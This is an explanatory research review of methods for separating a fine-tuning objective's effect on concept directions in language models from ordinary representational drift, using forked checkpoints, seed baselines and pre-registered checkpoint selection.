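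Repeated runs made a large difference in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture of both. At regular intervals, they measured the shape of the activations with the loop-finding method used on modular addition. All three conditions minimised the same kind of loss on different examples, so the study strictly compares training data.

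In the main experiment, Malhotra and colleagues trained each model once per condition, and the conditions looked different by the end. A single run per condition gives no estimate of chance variation, so for three of the models they repeated the early part of training with three random seeds per condition. In these repeats, runs from different conditions differed no more than expected if the condition labels had been assigned at random, with p-values between 0.92 and 0.998. Malhotra and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at the end of training, where they report the clearest separation, so there is no estimate of how much runs would differ by chance at that point.

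*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), a study of objective families, only partly controls for drift. Billa ran 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models and measured the Procrustes distance, which ignores rotation, between each fine-tuned model and its pretrained starting point at seven depths. In all but one of the 190 ordinary training runs, later layers changed more than early ones.

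Some of these runs kept the pretraining objective, so they serve as a baseline. In Pythia-160M, continuing to predict the next token gave an average slope of 0.133 across depths, with a standard deviation of 0.007 over three seeds. SimCSE, an objective that trains a model to give similar vectors to two noisy versions of the same sentence, gave a slope of 0.424 with a standard deviation of 0.136. The new objective probably steepened the profile, but some of the slope would have appeared without it.

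The text, learning rate and optimiser state also differed from the original run, so even this baseline is not ordinary continued pretraining. Billa compared the slopes of separate runs but not their concept directions. The results therefore don't show how much more a new objective turns a direction than normal drift does.

Billa's other control equalised the size of updates across layers by changing each layer's weights by 0.1% of their norm at every step. The optimiser still set the direction. In Pythia-160M, the slope for next-token prediction fell from 0.131 to zero, so the slope in ordinary training may have come from larger updates in later layers. The control addresses that confound, but equal-sized updates can still produce drift.

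In smaller models, too, a late measurement can show drift instead of the objective. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) trained a two-layer model on English and then on German or Finnish, and compared its internal vectors with those of an English-only model, with one run per condition. The paper notes that lower similarity could reflect general drift, and it proposes more seeds and a control with scrambled sentences. This control would show how much the representation moves when the model trains on new words without normal sentence structure.

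Noise between checkpoints makes a single endpoint even less reliable. *MaP* (Wang, Tian et al., 2025) compared language models trained on different collections of text and found that their benchmark curves often crossed, even late in training. The model that looked best could therefore depend on when training stopped. Averaging the weights of the last four checkpoints made progress much steadier on most benchmarks.

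Weight averaging is less suitable for studying drift because it blurs the movement being measured. Finding the direction at each of several late checkpoints and averaging the comparisons would reduce the noise without combining the checkpoints' weights.

### Mistaking an early direction for the final rule

A direction that is prominent during memorisation may have little to do with the rule the model eventually learns. In modular addition, even networks that never generalised came to concentrate more strongly on a few frequencies. To link a direction to the learned rule, it has to pass a test on held-out data, and ablation has to show that the model depends on it for that data.

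The same internal state can have opposite effects at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a 160-million-parameter language model on sentences that mention one name twice and should end with the other. For example, "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a drink to" should end with "Anna". Early in training, the model preferred the repeated name by 0.753 points on average, but at the end it preferred the correct name by 3.790 points.

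At the early checkpoint, disrupting activations at the second mention of the repeated name reversed the model's preference for the wrong name. In the finished model, the same kind of disruption weakened the preference for the correct name. A probe might find the repeated name at that position at both checkpoints, but it would not show that the effect on the answer had reversed.

Held-out accuracy is a poor measure for such a test before the grokking onset. In the earlier example with invented scores, memorisation outweighed the general rule by 10 points to 6 on held-out pairs. Removing the rule's directions would increase the wrong answer's lead from 4 points to 10, but accuracy would be zero before and after. Removing the memorising directions would put the right answer 6 points ahead. The gap between the right and wrong answers' scores therefore distinguishes the two kinds of direction,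 and removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage to expect from any ablation.

### Forking one checkpoint

A forked-run experiment combines these controls. The researcher trains four copies of one checkpoint, two under objective A and two under objective B, each with a different data order. All four need the same starting optimiser state, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. After training, the researcher uses the same inputs and method to find the concept's direction in each copy, then compares every pair of directions.

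The pair of A runs and the pair of B runs show how much directions differ between runs with the same objective. This baseline includes drift, the effect of data order and measurement noise. The other four pairs, each with one A run and one B run, show how much directions differ between objectives. The numbers below are invented.

| | Mostly drift | Large effect of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Angle within an objective | 35° | 35° |
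| Angle between objectives | 37° | 60° |
| Cosine within | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| Cosine between | 0.799 | 0.500 |
| Objective's share of the squared difference | 10% | 64% |

Subtracting the angles would be misleading, because independent changes in many dimensions don't add up in degrees. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ), which gives a simple estimate of the objective's share:

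share = (cos θ_within − cos θ_between) ÷ (1 − cos θ_between).

In the first case, the objective explains little of the difference, though someone who saw only the 37 degrees might have attributed all of it to the objective. In the second case, the objective explains most of the difference, even though runs under the same objective are also 35 degrees apart.

The estimate of 10% would be very uncertain with only four runs. Four runs can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so even if the objective had no effect, the runs would separate perfectly by objective one time in three. At least four runs per objective are needed to bring that chance below 5%, since four allow 35 divisions and three allow only 10.

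The angles within A and within B should also be reported separately. If they were 20 and 50 degrees, their average would still be 35, but objective B would produce much more variation than A. Larger updates under B could be the reason, and a version of Billa's update-size control could test that.

Every angle needs to be measured both before and after correcting for a common rotation. If the correction reduces the angle between objectives from 60 to 36 degrees and leaves the angle within each objective at 35, then the objective rotated the whole space but had little effect on the concept's place within it.

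### How far near-identical forks diverge

A single pair of runs is a poor baseline because tiny differences can grow quickly. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps and forked it at several checkpoints. In one experiment, they changed the weights of one copy at step 2,000 by a relative amount of about 10⁻⁵, then trained both copies on the same batches. After 200 more steps, the copies' most likely next tokens differed at 35.7% of positions, although their validation losses were almost equal.

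Disagreement between forks depended strongly on the checkpoint they started from. After 1,000 more steps, forks from step 2,000 disagreed on about 27% of tokens, compared with 1% to 1.5% for forks from step 4,000. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average was 2.3%. A baseline from one checkpoint or model may therefore be useless for another.

The learning rate explains much of this variation. Across ten checkpoints, it correlated at 0.98 with how far the later updates diverged, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score designed by Liu, Xie and colleagues. Two forks can look stable just because they no longer take large steps, so the baseline has to use the same learning-rate schedule as the comparison between objectives.

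Changing the data order had a larger and more persistent effect than changing the weights. The average distance between the forks' updates was 1.43 times the size of an update. Two perpendicular updates of equal length would be 1.41 times that length apart, so the forks moved in almost unrelated directions at each step. A baseline that only perturbs the weights would therefore underestimate the variation in an experiment where the data order also differs.

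Small changes to Adam's running averages had about the same effect as small changes to the weights. If the A runs kept the old optimiser state and the B runs started with a fresh one, that difference alone could make their results diverge. Runs can also differ when their settings are identical. In *Forking*, repeated runs with the same seed already had slightly different training losses at step 2.

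Liu, Xie and colleagues measured outputs, weights and gradients, so we can't tell from these figures how far concept directions turn. Many of the changed predictions were close to ties, where a small change in scores is enough to switch the top token. The internal representations may have changed much less than a disagreement of 35.7% suggests.

### Choosing checkpoints in advance

Researchers who pick checkpoints after seeing the results can choose ones where the objectives happen to look different. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* avoided this by developing a checkpoint selection rule on five pairs of runs and finalizing it before training ten new pairs.

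The rule covered only training before held-out accuracy first passed 95%, and it excluded points where the weight norm was within 5% of its starting value. It divided the remaining points into a three-by-three grid by weight norm and training loss. From each run, the rule selected the point closest to the centre of each cell the run reached. A cell counted only if it contained at least three runs from each weight-decay setting. Six of the nine cells qualified, giving 114 checkpoints in the new runs.

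The study then continued each checkpoint three times with normal training and three times with weight decay tripled for 200 steps. Each normal run shared its data order with one perturbed run, so the two differed only in weight decay. The three repeats used different data orders and gave an estimate of chance variation:

reliability = variance between checkpoints ÷ (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats).

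Reliability was 0.93 after 500 steps, 0.59 after 1,000 and 0.53 after 2,000. It fell because the repeats diverged faster, not because the checkpoints became more alike. Long forks therefore need more repeats, and a short fork may reveal an effect that chance variation would later hide. Changing weight decay altered the optimiser rather than the prediction loss, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a new objective.

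The study supports starting all forks from the same checkpoint. It tested whether 15 measures of weights, representations and gradients could help match checkpoints from separate runs. Adding these measures to weight norm and loss improved the matches by 16%, but 30% of placebo versions did at least as well. Two checkpoints with similar losses and internal geometry may still respond differently to the same training.

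For a study of premature settling, the rule would have to select later checkpoints. One could fix the noise threshold and the interval between checkpoints beforehand, use them to find when settling occurs in pilot runs, and then fork new runs at set distances before and after that point.

### Forks before and after settling

A fork made after a direction has settled can only show what the objectives do from then on. Suppose objective A would lead a model to represent a concept along one direction and objective B along another, but the direction settles in the first 5,000 steps. If forks for both objectives start from an A checkpoint at step 20,000, they all inherit A's direction. Forks with different objectives may then end 37 degrees apart, compared with 35 degrees for forks with the same objective, even though separate training from step 1,000 would have shown a large effect.

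In an invented example, the early fork might give angles of 50 degrees within an objective and 70 degrees between objectives. The objective's share would then be 46%, compared with 10% for the late fork. Both results could be correct if the objective shaped the direction early and changing the objective later did little to move it.

The abstract-pretraining experiment fits this pattern, since extra training helped when it came early and had no benefit on average when it came later. But the experiment measured question answering, so it doesn't show that the benefit came from an early choice of direction.

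The training-state study cites work in which networks were most sensitive to small changes early in training. Runs forked early may so end with different solutions under the same objective, such as different key frequencies in modular addition, and may have no matching direction to compare. An early fork therefore needs more runs and a concept that all of them represent. Forking at several points would show when the objective's effect fades.

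### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have made the full comparison in small transformers. The closest studies each include part of it.

| Study | Models | Repeats under one objective | Different objectives | Directions compared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-state study | One-layer transformers | Yes | No, a change in weight decay | No |
| Liu, Xie and colleagues | Language models, 77 million and 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | No | No |
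| Malhotra and colleagues | Language models, 1 to 7 billion parameters | Early training only, three models | Different training data | No |
| Billa | 15 language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters | Three seeds for two models | Yes | No |
| Mutlu | Small image classifiers | No | Different task orders, then the same objective | No, CKA only |

The claim that researchers mistake late drift for the effect of an objective is an inference from evidence that representations can move without a change in behaviour, and from the lack of drift controls in post-training studies. Nobody has measured how often the mistake happens or how large it is.

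This test would take little compute on modular addition. It could compare the usual loss with squared error on the same training pairs, with forks before the onset of grokking, at the onset, and after the key directions settle. The networks would need to train on random batches, because runs that use every training pair at each step, like those of 575-lab, have no data order to vary. Forks of such runs under the same objective would differ only by rounding errors, which would make drift look smaller than it is in ordinary training.
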